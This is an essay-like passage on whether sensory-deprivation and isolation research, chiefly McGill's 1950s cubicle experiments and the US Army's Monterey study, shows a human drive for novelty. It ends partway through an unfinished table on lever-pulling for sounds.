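# Sensory deprivation and prolonged isolation as tests of an unmet novelty drive

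## What an unmet novelty drive would look like

Sensory deprivation means reducing light, sound and touch as far as possible, usually in a dark, silent room. Prolonged isolation is a looser term for long periods spent with few or no other people, mostly in one place, with little to distinguish one day from the next. Psychologists began to study both in earnest in the 1950s. Similar conditions occur in polar stations, spacecraft, prisons and religious retreats. All of these settings can help test whether people want new experience in something like the way they want food, so that going without it produces a kind of hunger.

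A novelty drive would be a motive to obtain new or informative input for its own sake, which grows when unmet and eases when met. Nearly everyone enjoys a change, but people can go without many things they enjoy without craving them more and more. An opera lover who misses a season does not start to crave singing of any kind. Hunger does grow this way during a fast, so taking novelty away ought to be the most direct test of a drive for it. But isolation seldom takes away only novelty, and a person who begs to leave a silent room may be bored, lonely, frightened or stiff.

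### What psychologists meant by a drive

In *Drives*, Young and Brown trace the term "drive" to Robert Woodworth, who introduced it to American psychology in 1918. He borrowed it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy that makes it go. Woodworth's successors soon used the word in the plural and wrote of a hunger drive, a thirst drive and a sex drive. The model came from physiology. Walter Cannon had coined the term homeostasis for the steady chemical state that the body needs to survive, and Curt Richter showed how behaviour can maintain it. Rats without adrenal glands lose salt in their urine and die within 10 to 15 days. Richter found that when these rats have free access to salt water, they drink several times the normal amount and survive indefinitely.

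Clark Hull turned this into a general theory in 1943. A bodily need sets up a drive, the drive energises whatever habits the situation calls up, and the animal learns the responses that reduce it. A drive in the full mid-century sense is a state that builds with deprivation, energises behaviour and subsides when the animal gets what it was deprived of. Some psychologists doubted that the concept explained anything. Robert Bolles argued in 1958 that psychologists who spoke of drives were merely covering their ignorance of the stimuli that act on the animal.

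### Why exploration did not fit

Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, named five drives that theorists found hard to avoid once they began a list: hunger, thirst, pain, maternal and sex. Animals also act and learn when none of these drives is at work. According to the encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives*, rats will learn to turn a wheel that opens the next compartment, even when it contains neither food nor a mate. Mice given two levers overwhelmingly prefer the one that moves.

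Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thought it unlikely that animals learn to want to explore because exploring once led to food, as a defender of the list could argue. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, pointed out that exploration appears soon after birth. Infant rhesus monkeys handle objects within days, and by two or three months they will learn simple problems for no reward except something to handle. A hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats, and a bird may approach a strange object at the risk of its life. Exploration is not entirely separate from hunger, though. About twenty studies of hungry or thirsty rats gave inconsistent results, but the better-controlled ones suggest that deprivation of food or water increases exploration.

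Another option was to add a curiosity drive to the list, as several theorists did, but it differed from the other drives in two ways. First, it had no bodily shortage behind it. Zuckerman writes in *Theoretical background* that theorists in the 1950s traced it to novel stimuli or tensions within the brain, whereas other drives had "cyclically arising tissue deficits". Second, Freud and many behaviourists held that behaviour aims to minimise stimulation and excitement, but an animal that explores increases both. Berlyne remarked that anyone who has had to manage a child with nothing to do must have doubted that theory.

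A more radical answer was to stop assuming that activity needs a drive to start it. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), Woodworth had already described exploration as innate, and Robert White argued in 1959 that much behaviour aims at having effects on one's surroundings. On this view, hunger and thirst interrupt such activity more than they cause it. White's idea predicts a different remedy for isolation. If people in an empty room miss having something to act on, a familiar chore should help them about as much as news would.

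### Hebb's middle level

Donald Hebb, who became head of psychology at McGill University in Montreal in 1948 (Brown, 2026, *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*), had himself taken the radical line. In a 1949 book he argued that the brain is always active, so psychology needs to explain only the direction of behaviour. In an experiment in his department, students grew miserable and could not think connectedly after some hours with almost nothing to see or hear. This unsettled him, because thought that sustains itself should not break down when the input stops.

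Hebb found an answer in new work on the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex by two routes. The direct route is quick and carries the message. The other passes through a network of fibres where messages mix, and it excites wide areas of cortex. This excitation makes the cortex more responsive, and without it the direct signals arrive but go no farther. Hebb called the guiding effect of a stimulus its cue function and the excitatory effect its arousal function. He proposed that arousal is the general drive of the older theories, "an engine but not a steering gear".

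Performance is poor at very low arousal, best at moderate levels, and poor again at very high arousal, as in people who freeze when their building is on fire. An animal tends to repeat whatever raises its arousal when it is low, and finds relief in whatever lowers it when it is high. A mild threat or puzzle therefore attracts and a severe one repels, which is how Hebb explained the appeal of murder stories and the effort people put into bridge. In a silent room, a person's arousal falls below the best level, so they should welcome almost anything that raises it.

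In Hebb's theory, an isolated person has too little drive and seeks stimulation to increase it. The behaviour still resembles hunger, since seeking should rise as deprivation goes on, but the mechanism is the reverse of Hull's. The theory also gives novelty no special place. New things are a good way to raise drive because they arouse more than familiar ones, but a loud noise might also work.

Sheldon (1969) noted that many field studies and some laboratory work found animals avoiding novelty more often than approaching it, and that several authors had proposed an optimal middle level to reconcile the findings. But if a theorist sets that level only after seeing what the animal did, it will fit any result. The theory can be tested by changing arousal independently and predicting which way the preference will move.

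### Berlyne on curiosity

Berlyne's laboratory did this, at first by accident. Some of its rats lived next to a room of noisy counting machines and others in a quiet room. In the test, pressing a bar briefly turned on a brighter light or a buzzer, which was either familiar to the rats or new. The rats from the noisy quarters worked harder for the familiar change, and the rats from the quiet quarters worked harder for the new one. Berlyne guessed that noise had raised arousal, and tested the guess with methamphetamine, which raises it directly. In a 15-minute session, rats on the drug pressed on average 9.0 times for a familiar change of light and 3.9 times for a new one. Rats given only salt water pressed 4.8 times for the familiar change and 11.7 times for the new one. The rats' preference for novelty thus depended on their being calm, which may also matter for people who are frightened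 in isolation.

The textbook page *Competence Motivation* records that in 1954 Berlyne defined curiosity as a drive that novel stimuli arouse and continued exposure to them reduces. Taken literally, this means a person with nothing new in sight has nothing to be curious about. Berlyne later separated two kinds of exploration. Specific exploration starts from an uncomfortable lack of a particular piece of information and ends when the person gets it. Diversive exploration is the search for stimulation from any source and with any content, as long as it offers about the right amount of surprise, complexity or change. This second kind is what a novelty drive would produce in isolation, and Berlyne reported that it grows markedly after several hours in a very monotonous setting.

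The distinction has some experimental support. People who had seen a pair of figures for a second or less tended to ask for the more complex one again, presumably to finish looking at it. After three seconds or more, they tended to ask for the simpler one, which they seem to have found more pleasant. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, objected that earlier theories could not explain why people seek out curiosity, and proposed that curiosity is a deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in what they know. Isolation can also create such gaps. A person in a windowless cell may badly want to know what time it is, and a clock would satisfy that want without adding any variety.

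Most people would expect an unmet novelty drive to feel like boredom, but theorists disagree about what bodily state boredom reflects. Some class it with stress. Thackray (1980), in *Boredom and Monotony as a Consequence of Automation*, reviewed the laboratory evidence for the US Federal Aviation Administration and concluded that boredom goes with low or falling bodily arousal. In studies from the 1930s, for instance, people who reported growing boredom at a repetitive task also showed falling oxygen consumption and blood pressure, and a stimulant drug relieved the boredom. This fits Hebb's theory well but Hull's less well, because Hull's theory predicts that a drive should make an animal more active, and Thackray's bored subjects mostly became sleepy. Drowsiness in an isolated person is therefore not evidence against a desire for novelty, though it makes the desire harder to see. It is more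 useful to observe what the person does when stimulation becomes available.

### Five signs to look for

Hunger and thirst suggest what to ask of any case.

1. Seeking rises with time deprived. Monkeys that experimenters kept in the dark for up to eight hours pressed a lever for a flash of light more often the longer they had been there. A complaint at the end of a long stay does not establish this; it takes a comparison between shorter and longer stays.
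2. Seeking falls once stimulation arrives. Animals press less for light as a session goes on. Tired paws could explain that, but a spell of irregularly flashing light beforehand also reduces the pressing, which tiredness cannot explain.
3. Poorer stimuli become acceptable, as stale bread does to the hungry. Psychologists call this raised readiness to work for or accept any stimulation stimulus hunger. At McGill it took the form of grown students asking again and again for an old stock-market report.
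4. People pay a cost for a change. Carl Warden measured the strength of rats' drives, the exploratory one included, by how often they crossed an electrified grille to reach what they wanted. In people, the telling case is a drastic act, one that buys a change of input at a real price in pain, money, safety or standing.
5. Novelty satisfies where company, freedom or comfort does not. Food relieves hunger and a conversation does not; a drive for novelty needs the same kind of selectivity.

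Rising and falling demand, together with low standards, would show a drive for some sort of stimulation. *Stimulation Drives* claims no more than that, arguing that a drive for stimulation and for change in it explains nearly all the animal findings without assuming that animals want to learn anything. How much a person or animal will give up or endure for stimulation indicates the strength of the drive but reveals little about its object. Only selectivity points to novelty in particular, and it is the hardest of the five signs to observe outside a laboratory, because opening a cell door gives a prisoner news, company and freedom at the same time.

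Even in a laboratory, seeking novelty can look just like avoiding the familiar. One experiment with rats separated the two. The experimenters held each rat in the stem of a T-shaped maze, behind a glass door through which it could see one white arm and one black arm. They took the rat out, replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rat choose. It had seen both colours equally, so dislike of the familiar gave it no reason to prefer either arm. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed.

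### What isolation takes away

Isolation usually combines five losses, and each brings its own explanation for why a person might want out.

| Condition | What the person loses | Example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory deprivation | Amount of stimulation | A dark, silent room | A want of any stimulation, new or not |
| Perceptual deprivation | Pattern, while light and sound go on | Frosted goggles and constant noise | Distress at not being able to perceive or think clearly |
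| Monotony | Change, while pattern remains | Months in the same few rooms | Drowsiness, or having nothing worth doing |
| Social isolation | Contact with other people | A lone lighthouse keeper | Loneliness |
| Confinement | Freedom to move about or leave | A locked ward | A wish for exercise, liberty or control |

Monotony is the condition closest to a simple lack of novelty, and the best evidence would come from people who have light, company and room to move but see nothing new. Such people are rare. Members of a small crew always have the same company, so a visitor would bring them both social contact and novelty. A prisoner alone in a bare cell may suffer four or five of the losses together.

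Questionnaires only partly separate the need for novelty from the need for company. Krpan (2022), in *Exploring the need for external input*, gave 397 American adults statements about needing other people, material things and new sensations, such as "Without new experiences, I feel half-dead". The answers fell into three groups, which suggests three distinct needs. But the needs for people and for new sensations correlated at 0.74, the highest correlation of any pair, and the statement "I need other people to escape boredom" belonged with the social group. People with a strong need for novelty also tend to have a strong need for company, so finding that sociable people cope badly with isolation does not show whether they missed company or novelty.

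Fear complicates all five conditions. Thackray reports that volunteers who stayed to the end of deprivation studies found them boring rather than frightening, while those who asked for early release left mainly out of fear or apprehension. In two seven-day studies, one of perceptual deprivation and one of immobilisation, the volunteers who quit had higher adrenaline than those who stayed, whose levels were no different from a comparison group's. On this evidence, volunteers quit more often to escape fear than to satisfy a novelty drive, even though giving up money for a change of scene is the kind of drastic act the drive predicts. Requests to keep, repeat or pay for dull input are a better measure of the drive.

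## The McGill University cubicle experiments, 1951 to 1954

Between 1951 and 1954, psychologists in Donald Hebb's department at McGill paid students to lie on a bed for days and do nothing. In *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972), Zubek, who ran a later isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba, described this as the first experimental work on sensory deprivation. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first report in 1954, and Bexton, Scott and B. K. Doane each wrote a doctoral thesis on the work. The experiments became famous for the students' hallucinations, but their requests for dull recordings are more informative about a novelty drive.

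### Radar screens and confessions

In 1951 Hebb obtained a grant from the Defence Research Board of Canada, the military's research agency, to study monotony systematically. Heron (1957) wrote in *The pathology of boredom* that the research was needed because soldiers and factory workers increasingly had little to do but watch instruments (passage reprinted in Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago*, 2007). Time magazine's reporter gave the same reason, citing radar operators who miss a strange blip after hours of watching an unchanging screen.

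The sponsors also worried about Communist interrogation. In 1949 the Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty had confessed at a show trial to plotting against the state, and reports soon followed of American prisoners in Korea who seemed to have changed their loyalties. Many people in the West feared that Communist interrogators had found a way to remake minds, which came to be called "brainwashing." Zubek believed that the interrogators had relied on solitary confinement and bare surroundings, without drugs or physical torture, but Mindszenty later wrote that his jailers had beaten him.

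Hebb told a Harvard symposium in 1958 that the McGill work had begun with the problem of brainwashing, and that his group had not been allowed to say so in its first publication. Journalists guessed the connection anyway. Time's reporter suggested that depriving the brain of sensation might explain the confessions obtained by brainwashing, but added that Heron did not intend to speculate. The group's interest in brainwashing explains why its study of boredom included a test of propaganda.

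### Inside the cubicle

*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes the arrangement in detail. The student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle lined with white cloth, under a shielded 60-watt lamp that stayed on day and night. He wore a translucent plastic mask that let him see light but no shapes, and he kept it on even at meals and on the toilet. Over cotton gloves he wore stiff cardboard cuffs that ran from the elbow to beyond the fingertips. The constant hum of fans and an air conditioner masked other sounds. A microphone and speaker near his head let him talk to the experimenters.

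This was perceptual deprivation, and it was not especially restful. Brain-wave electrodes stayed glued to the students' scalps throughout. The students could brush their teeth and rinse their hands and faces, but could not otherwise wash. They ate sitting on the edge of the bed and could smoke one cigarette after each meal. At first the experimenters fed them whenever they asked, but later had to switch to three fixed meals a day. Doane gave no reason for the change, but meals brought company, a cigarette and the use of their hands, so bored students may have asked for food even when they weren't hungry.

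### How long they stayed

Volunteers earned $20 a day. Hebb calculated in his 1955 paper on drives that this came to more than $7,000 a year plus room and board, far more than a student could earn elsewhere. Volunteers saw the apparatus before they signed up. Doane turned away those who doubted they could stand it, and asked the rest to volunteer only if they meant to complete the agreed stay of three to six days. They could still leave whenever they found it intolerable.

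*A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) summarised the first published study, of 22 male students. Some had looked forward to quiet time for planning a term paper. The students slept for four to eight hours, then grew bored and restless, sang, whistled and tried to explore the cubicle. Many left after only two or three days. In 1954 the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient* reprinted a *McGill Daily* item that put the shortest stay at nine hours and the longest at five days.

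Doane listed hours for his own students and for those of the earlier students who had hallucinated.

| Group | Students | Hours in the experiment | Reported hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cubicle students (Bexton, Heron and Scott) | 29 | 30 to 135, average 75 (only for the 18 who hallucinated) | 18 |
| Doane's cubicle students | 13 | 46 to 120, average 90 | 9 |
| Doane's mask-only students, free to move about | 4 | 78 to 110, average 90 | 2 |

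Doane set each student's planned stay separately and did not report the lengths, so his figures do not give an exact rate of early release. Two of his 13 cubicle students left at 46 and 67 hours, before even the shortest planned stay was over, although the group had promised to finish and knew what was coming.

Three of the experimenters also went into isolation and stayed 144, 146 and 150 hours, longer than any student in Doane's lists. They wore the same goggles and cuffs and heard the same hum, but they had a professional interest in the outcome and knew exactly what the experiment involved. Their longer stays suggest that endurance depended heavily on what the stay meant to the person, which makes quitting a poor measure of how much anyone needed new input.

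### What happened to their thinking

Most students who tried to study during isolation failed. Their thoughts wandered, and Time's reporter wrote that their arithmetic fell to primary-school level. According to Zubek, isolated students did poorly on Bexton, Heron and Scott's tests of verbal fluency, anagrams and number problems, but could still repeat strings of digits and learn pairs of items as well as before. Their manual dexterity declined, though their sense of touch grew sharper. After leaving, some had headaches, could not study and wrote badly, sometimes for as long as 24 hours.

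Doane tested vision before isolation and again about 20 minutes after release, and gave the same tests to 13 control students who had spent the time normally. Four measures changed significantly more in the isolated group. For example, the isolated students saw a still point of light in a dark room drift more persistently. They also judged the size of distant objects more by the size of the image on the eye and less by the objects' real size. They did not differ reliably from the controls on pencil mazes or on three short tests of perceptual speed.

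Zubek noted that thinking generally suffers more during isolation than just after it. He argued that this makes sense if isolation creates a drive for stimulation, because the drive should be strongest during isolation. Drowsiness would explain the difference equally well. In Doane's brain-wave recordings, the alpha rhythm, which is typical of relaxed wakefulness, gradually slowed, and a startling stimulus briefly reversed the slowing. Hebb's theory of low arousal predicts this pattern, but so would any account in which the students were simply becoming sluggish.

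### The hallucinations

Neither the experimenters nor the first students expected hallucinations. These usually began when a student's eyes were closed, and the images seemed to be in front of him instead of in his imagination. Doane sorted them into four levels: patches or streaks of light, repeated patterns like wallpaper, objects such as animals or ships, and whole scenes. Time magazine reported some of the more elaborate ones, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across the snow and a set of giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft. One student felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm.

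The first images appeared after an average of 33 hours in the earlier group and 31 hours in Doane's group. Individual times ranged from half an hour to 85 hours. Ten of the 29 students in the earlier group progressed to the more complex kinds of images. Students could rarely choose what they saw. When an experimenter asked one to see a bottle of beer, he reported an empty bottle, upside down.

Demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects can guess what an experimenter expects, could have produced some of this. Doane instructed his students to report any images, and by then newspapers had covered the experiment. But 9 of his 13 students hallucinated, against 18 of 29 in the earlier group, a difference too small to suggest that the instruction had much effect. Seven of the earlier students were unsure whether they had been awake or when the images came, so that group's total is uncertain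 too. Later laboratories, many of which used stricter definitions, found far fewer hallucinations.

Doane tried to find out which part of the treatment caused the hallucinations. He put five students who were hallucinating into complete darkness. The images grew more vivid for a few minutes, then vanished within two hours in three students and faded greatly in the other two. Two students who had spent most of their stay in darkness began to hallucinate almost at once when Doane replaced their opaque masks with translucent ones. Featureless light therefore seemed to produce hallucinations more readily than darkness did.

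He also paid four students $15 a day to wear the mask while living almost normally, and encouraged them to talk, play records, listen to the radio and walk about. Two of the four hallucinated, one of them for the first time during a walk outdoors. Three reported the visual distortions common in the cubicle group, such as flat surfaces that seemed to bulge when the mask came off. Because these students could walk about and talk to people, they were hardly short of novelty. Their hallucinations seem to have come from the loss of visual pattern rather than from an unmet novelty drive.

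### Doane's explanation

Doane thought that a brain without patterned input becomes oversensitive and starts to produce patterns of its own. He began from patients in whom part of the brain had lost its usual signals. In one French survey, nearly 93 per cent of 1,576 amputations had left the patient with sensations from the missing limb. Surgeons had also long reported that elderly patients became delirious and had visual hallucinations when both eyes were bandaged after cataract operations. Some surgeons avoided this by uncovering the healthy eye at once and letting the patient sit up.

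To explain why this would matter, Doane used the "law of denervation" of the physiologists Walter Cannon and Arturo Rosenblueth. When a chain of nerve cells is cut, the cells beyond the cut become unusually sensitive to nerve impulses and chemicals. The effect is strongest just past the cut and weakens farther along. In the laboratory, for example, muscles that have lost their nerve supply contract in response to chemicals already present in the tissue.

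Doane extended this to the cubicle. Cells in the visual areas of the brain normally receive constantly changing signals from the eyes. A blank field leaves many of them idle, and over hours they grow more sensitive. They then begin to respond to stray activity in neighbouring cells, which sets off new sequences of firing that the person sees as images. The early visual areas, which are closest to the missing input, should become sensitive first and produce lights and lines. Areas farther along should take longer and produce objects and scenes.

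This fits the delay of a day or more, the usual progression from simple images to complex ones, and the improved sense of touch. Doane found that images became more frequent when students moved about or felt uncomfortable, which makes sense if sensitive cells need some general stimulation to set them off. That need may also explain why the images faded in the dark. Doane acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated this sensitisation in the cortex. He also had to assume that idle cells behave like disconnected ones, because the students' brains were intact. Herman (1966) later wrote a thesis on the idea, *Effects of Perceptual Isolation on the CNS*, under Heron's supervision at McMaster University.

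### The stock-market report

Hebb's 1955 paper is the usual source for the story about the stock-market report. He wrote that students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then developed a need for almost any kind of stimulation. In a preliminary study, they could ask to hear recordings. Some had a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, which a student might request 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others had an old stock-market report and asked for it repeatedly, but Hebb gave no count of those requests.

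Zubek traced the story to Bexton's 1953 thesis. By his account, Bexton offered isolated students a large amount of deliberately dull material, mostly excerpts from stock-market reports, advertisements from soap operas and religious sermons for children. The students asked for more of it in the second half of their stay than in the first. Zubek took the increase as a sign that a motive was building up.

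The story is true in substance, and the increase in requests over time makes it stronger than the anecdote alone. A student who asks for such a recording cannot be hoping to learn anything useful from it, and he gains nothing by pleasing the experimenter. But the comparison is flawed because students slept through much of their first several hours, so they would have made fewer requests in the first half even if their appetite for stimulation had never changed.

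The repetition also suggests that the drive was not for novelty in the strict sense. After 15 hearings, a talk on alcohol contains nothing new, but it still provides a human voice and a sound that changes from moment to moment, which the fan did not. A drive for new information should have weakened after two or three replays, whereas a drive for varied stimulation or company need not have.

### Ghosts and poltergeists

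Bexton, Heron, Scott and Doane also ran the propaganda study, which was about psychical phenomena and had five steps. Scott and his colleagues published it in full in 1959.

1. Before the experiment, students filled in scales that measured their attitudes to telepathy, clairvoyance, ghosts and poltergeists.
2. After about 18 hours in the cubicle, the isolated students could hear recorded talks arguing that such things are real.
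3. They could ask to hear the talks again as often as they liked, at no cost.
4. A control group heard the same talks without being isolated.
5. Both groups filled in the attitude scales again afterwards.

The free replays measured how much the students wanted something to listen to. Zubek credited Bexton with two experiments in which isolated students generally asked for whatever stimulation was offered, and these requests are good evidence of stimulus hunger. A comparison with the control group would add little, because control students who tired of the recordings about poltergeists could do something else.

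On the attitude scales, both groups moved towards belief in psychical phenomena, and the isolated students moved further. Zubek reported that the effect was still present two weeks after isolation ended. Hebb later described students who had gone to the library for books on psychical research, or who had become afraid of ghosts at night for the first time.

The students' change in belief cannot count as separate evidence for a novelty drive, because it may have come from their hunger for stimulation, from muddled thinking, or from both. Wanting to hear a message is different from believing it. Hunger for stimulation might still have affected belief, since more replays would mean more exposure to the argument. But the isolated students were also reasoning poorly by then, and some were hallucinating, which might have made ghosts seem more plausible.

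### What the CIA and Ewen Cameron made of it

American intelligence officers had followed the idea from the start. A CIA representative attended the meeting of Canadian, British and American defence scientists in Montreal in June 1951 at which Hebb suggested studying isolation. Isolation was one of many possible explanations for the prisoners' behaviour. A contributor to *Manipulation of Human Behaviour*, a 1961 collection edited by Albert Biderman and Herbert Zimmer, noted that writers had also linked the prisoners' compliance to drugs, hypnosis, lack of sleep, semi-starvation and group pressure.

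The CIA's 1963 interrogation manual, code-named KUBARK, judged that the McGill experiments had little direct application to interrogation because the circumstances were so different. It nevertheless advised interrogators that the more completely a cell shut out sights and sounds, the faster and more deeply a prisoner would be affected. The McGill students had slept on a good bed, were paid $20 a day and knew that they could leave. A prisoner has none of these, so the advice went well beyond what Hebb's group had tested.

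Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who directed McGill's Allan Memorial Institute, believed he could cure patients by wiping out their old patterns of behaviour and replacing them with new ones. He gave them intensive electroshock and long periods of drugged sleep, and played them recorded messages for up to 16 hours a day. During the messages he kept many of them in partial isolation, with goggles and arm coverings like those in Hebb's cubicles. He left one woman in isolation for 35 days, about six times as long as anyone had stayed in Hebb's cubicles. From 1957 to 1960 the CIA helped to pay for the work through a front organisation. The patients had come for treatment, mostly for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and did not know they were subjects of an experiment. In 1988 the CIA paid $750,000 to settle a lawsuit by nine of them.

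Cameron's work shows how readily others turned a study of boredom into a method of coercion, but it is useless as evidence about boredom, because his patients had so much done to them at once that nobody could attribute any effect to isolation. Its only merit is that his published findings did not support the more dramatic claims for isolation. Zubek listed a 1961 paper by Cameron and his colleagues among the longer studies that found few hallucinations or none.

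### Weighing the case

The McGill experiments provide only weak evidence for the first sign of a drive, that seeking increases with time deprived, because they compare two halves of the same stay and the students slept through part of the first half.

Nobody at McGill tested satiation, but Hebb remarked that students looked forward to being tested and then found the tests tiring. This could equally mean that a small amount of stimulation satisfied them or that concentrating had become hard work.

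The experiments' strongest evidence for a novelty drive is the participants' acceptance of poor stimuli. They included 15 requests for a children's talk on alcohol, which university students would not ordinarily make. This evidence does not depend on participants' descriptions of their moods or visions, and other researchers later found a similar appetite for poor stimuli under better controls.

Students who left early gave up $20 a day. Hebb described one who badly needed the money but quit to do hard labour for $7 or $8 a day. His choice is the most vivid evidence that people will accept a real loss to escape monotony, but the labouring job also gave him daylight, exercise, company and the freedom to wash. Hebb did not report which of these he wanted.

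That difficulty affects the whole case, because the cubicle took away ordinary comfort as well as imposing nearly every loss of isolation at once. The group was also small, with only 42 students in the cubicle (13 in Doane's study and 29 before it). All were men whom the experimenters had hired and, at least in Doane's study, screened for confidence. These choices limit how far the numbers generalise. Screening would make early release rarer than in the general population, while the itching, the glued electrodes and the cuffs would make it more common than boredom alone would.

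Doane could partly separate these causes because four of his students wore only the mask, so they could hear the radio and talk to people but could not see anything clearly. They stayed 90 hours on average, the same as the students in the cubicle. If he had also offered both groups the stock-market report, the difference in requests would have shown how much of the appetite for it came from the blank visual field and how much from having nothing and nobody to listen to.

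## The US Army's controlled repeat at Monterey, 1956 to 1962

The McGill psychologists never measured how much an ordinary student would see if he came in from a normal day, lay down in the same conditions and described what was in front of him. Without that comparison, nobody could tell which of the McGill effects needed days of deprivation. The US Army paid for a larger study that could make this comparison. The Human Resources Research Office, an Army contractor at George Washington University, ran it at the Presidio of Monterey, an Army post in California. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) reported the results in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*.

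The Army, like McGill's sponsors, became interested partly because of reports about American prisoners in Korea. The team began in 1956 by isolating its own research staff, and moved on to soldiers in 1959 once it was satisfied that the method was safe. The main experiments ran from November 1959 to June 1961.

### Four days in the dark

The subjects were 551 soldiers who had just finished their training. Their average age was 21, and they came from roughly the top 40 per cent of the Army in intelligence. The team showed them the cubicles, described the experiment and urged them not to volunteer unless they seriously meant to finish. Each man then answered in private, and 401 volunteered. The team randomly assigned 176 of these to isolation and another 176 to normal life as controls. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been equally willing at the start.

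Each isolated man spent up to 96 hours alone in a dark, nearly soundproof, seven-by-nine-foot room. He had a foam-rubber bed, a chemical toilet and a refrigerator stocked with water, canned liquid food, crackers and sugar cubes. He wore loose pyjamas and had no watch or cigarettes. He could walk about and could leave whenever he asked. Staff listened over an intercom day and night but did not talk to him. The only interruptions were four short tests over a loudspeaker, most in the second half of the stay. The controls lived in quarters nearby, did light work, and could use the library, the shop and the cinema.

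This was sensory deprivation in the strict sense, whereas McGill had used constant light and noise. The team had tried frosted goggles and rejected them as uncomfortable, so Monterey had no itching goggles, cuffs or glued electrodes to make men quit. But the men lost light, sound, company, tobacco, hot food and most of their activity all at once, and Myers and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing the combined effect. The main design therefore cannot separate a want of novelty from a want of company.

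### Who asked to leave

Sixty-five of the 176 men, or 37 per cent, asked for early release.

| Day | Men in the cubicles at the start | Asked to leave | Share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 10 | 6% |
| 2 | 166 | 17 | 10% |
| 3 | 149 | 24 | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 14 | 11% |

A need that grows when unmet would produce the rise over the first three days. The fall on the fourth day could mean that the least tolerant men had already left, or that the rest sensed the end was near. The differences between days are too small to be statistically reliable.

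Most of the men who left blamed tedium, boredom and restlessness, and almost all complained that they could not sleep any more and could not stand the boredom. Thackray, by contrast, wrote that volunteers who quit such studies did so mainly out of fear. On a questionnaire at Monterey, the men who left early did report more worry, fright and loneliness than those who stayed. In their closing chapter, Myers and colleagues give nervousness and a feeling that the silence or darkness was bearing in as examples of why men left, and do not mention boredom.

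Leaving early cost these men little money, since they had gained little by volunteering, but they lost standing and felt chagrin and guilt. Quite a number tried to take back their request to leave. Some, surprised when the experimenter arrived, said they must have been talking in their sleep. Asking for early release at Monterey was drastic only in this mild sense, but the men plainly did not do it lightly.

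An early time estimate often distinguished the men who would quit from those who would stay. In the later runs, the team asked each man after four hours what time he thought it was. Those who eventually quit guessed on average that nearly eight hours had passed, while those who stayed guessed about five. Among the quitters, men with larger errors tended to leave sooner.

### What grew and what did not

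A detector wired to the bed springs recorded how much each man moved. On the first day, the men who would later quit moved no more than the others, because nearly everyone slept. By the second day they were more restless than the others, and the more a quitter moved, the sooner he tended to leave (a correlation of −0.62 between movement and time to release).

Restlessness also grew in men who stayed to the end. Among the 23 of them with complete records, daytime movement increased on each successive day. This is the best evidence from Monterey for a state that builds as deprivation continues. It does not rely on self-report, and restless men dropping out cannot explain the increase, because the same 23 men were measured every day. However, a need for exercise would produce the same pattern. The men were free to exercise and many had planned to, but they spent almost all their time on the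 bed and said they had great difficulty carrying out any plan.

Other wants did not grow as expected. Many smokers had worried about going without cigarettes, yet very few men said afterwards that they had missed them. Myers and colleagues attributed this to the absence of the usual cues. The men also ate less than they wanted, and often did not feel like eating even when they were hungry. They lost 4.5 pounds on average, while the controls gained slightly. Weight loss was unrelated to how hungry the men said they had been.

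This complicates the comparison between novelty and food. If a smoker can go four days without missing tobacco because nothing reminds him of it, a man with nothing new in sight may feel the lack of novelty less than he would in a room with a window. A weak craving for novelty in a dark cubicle is therefore poor evidence against a novelty drive. The smokers were still somewhat affected, since they were more likely than non-smokers to leave early.

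Afterwards the team asked the men whether they would volunteer for a second term. Half the isolated men said yes, compared with seven in eight controls. The gap shows that isolation was unpleasant, but the controls had not been isolated, so they were in effect repeating their answer from a few days before. It is perhaps more surprising that so many of the isolated men were willing to spend days in the dark again.

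### Seeing things in the dark

To study hallucinations, the team asked men to lie in the dark with their eyes open for 30 minutes and describe what they saw. Thirty-five men did this after two or three days of isolation, and 37 controls did it without being isolated first. Scorers counted only what a man said he was seeing at that moment, and graded it on a version of McGill's four-level scale, from patches of light to whole scenes.

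Eight men in each group reported no sensations. The rest reported between one and 98, and the two men who reported the most, 83 and 98, were both controls. The average complexity was 1.73 for the isolated men and 1.64 for the controls, both between the ratings for a patch of light and a geometric shape.

The team checked whether this result was misleading. Isolated men might have seen more but talked less, so another 26 isolated men and 32 controls watched in silence and then answered questions by pulling a lever. The two groups again scored alike. Afterimages from daylight might have raised the controls' scores, but the controls did worse than the isolated men in the first ten minutes of the test and better in the last ten, when afterimages should have faded.

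On a questionnaire after release, by contrast, isolated men recalled far more visual experiences than controls, especially when neither had taken the 30-minute test. But the questionnaire covered all four days, and the isolated men, unlike the controls, had spent most of that time in darkness, awake or asleep. Myers and colleagues concluded that isolation does not heighten such sensations but gives a man more chances to have them. That interpretation explains how McGill could find so many hallucinations without showing that isolation had caused them. It fits poorly with their final conclusions, which list frequent and complex visual sensations among the effects of four days' deprivation.

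The Monterey study does not refute everything that McGill reported. Doane had found that featureless light brought on images more readily than darkness. The Monterey team used only darkness, and its scorers counted any glow or change of shade, so the two groups may have studied partly different things. The Army's study does show that an ordinary soldier may see lights, shapes and even scenes within an hour of lying down in the dark, so such experiences cannot measure a novelty drive that takes days to build.

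### Music, tones and noise

McGill's stock-market report suggested that isolated people will accept almost any stimulation. The Monterey team tested this idea with a lever in the wall and a loudspeaker. Each pull produced a few seconds of a sound or, in the last two experiments, of silence.

| Experiment | What a pull brought | Result |
|---|---|---|
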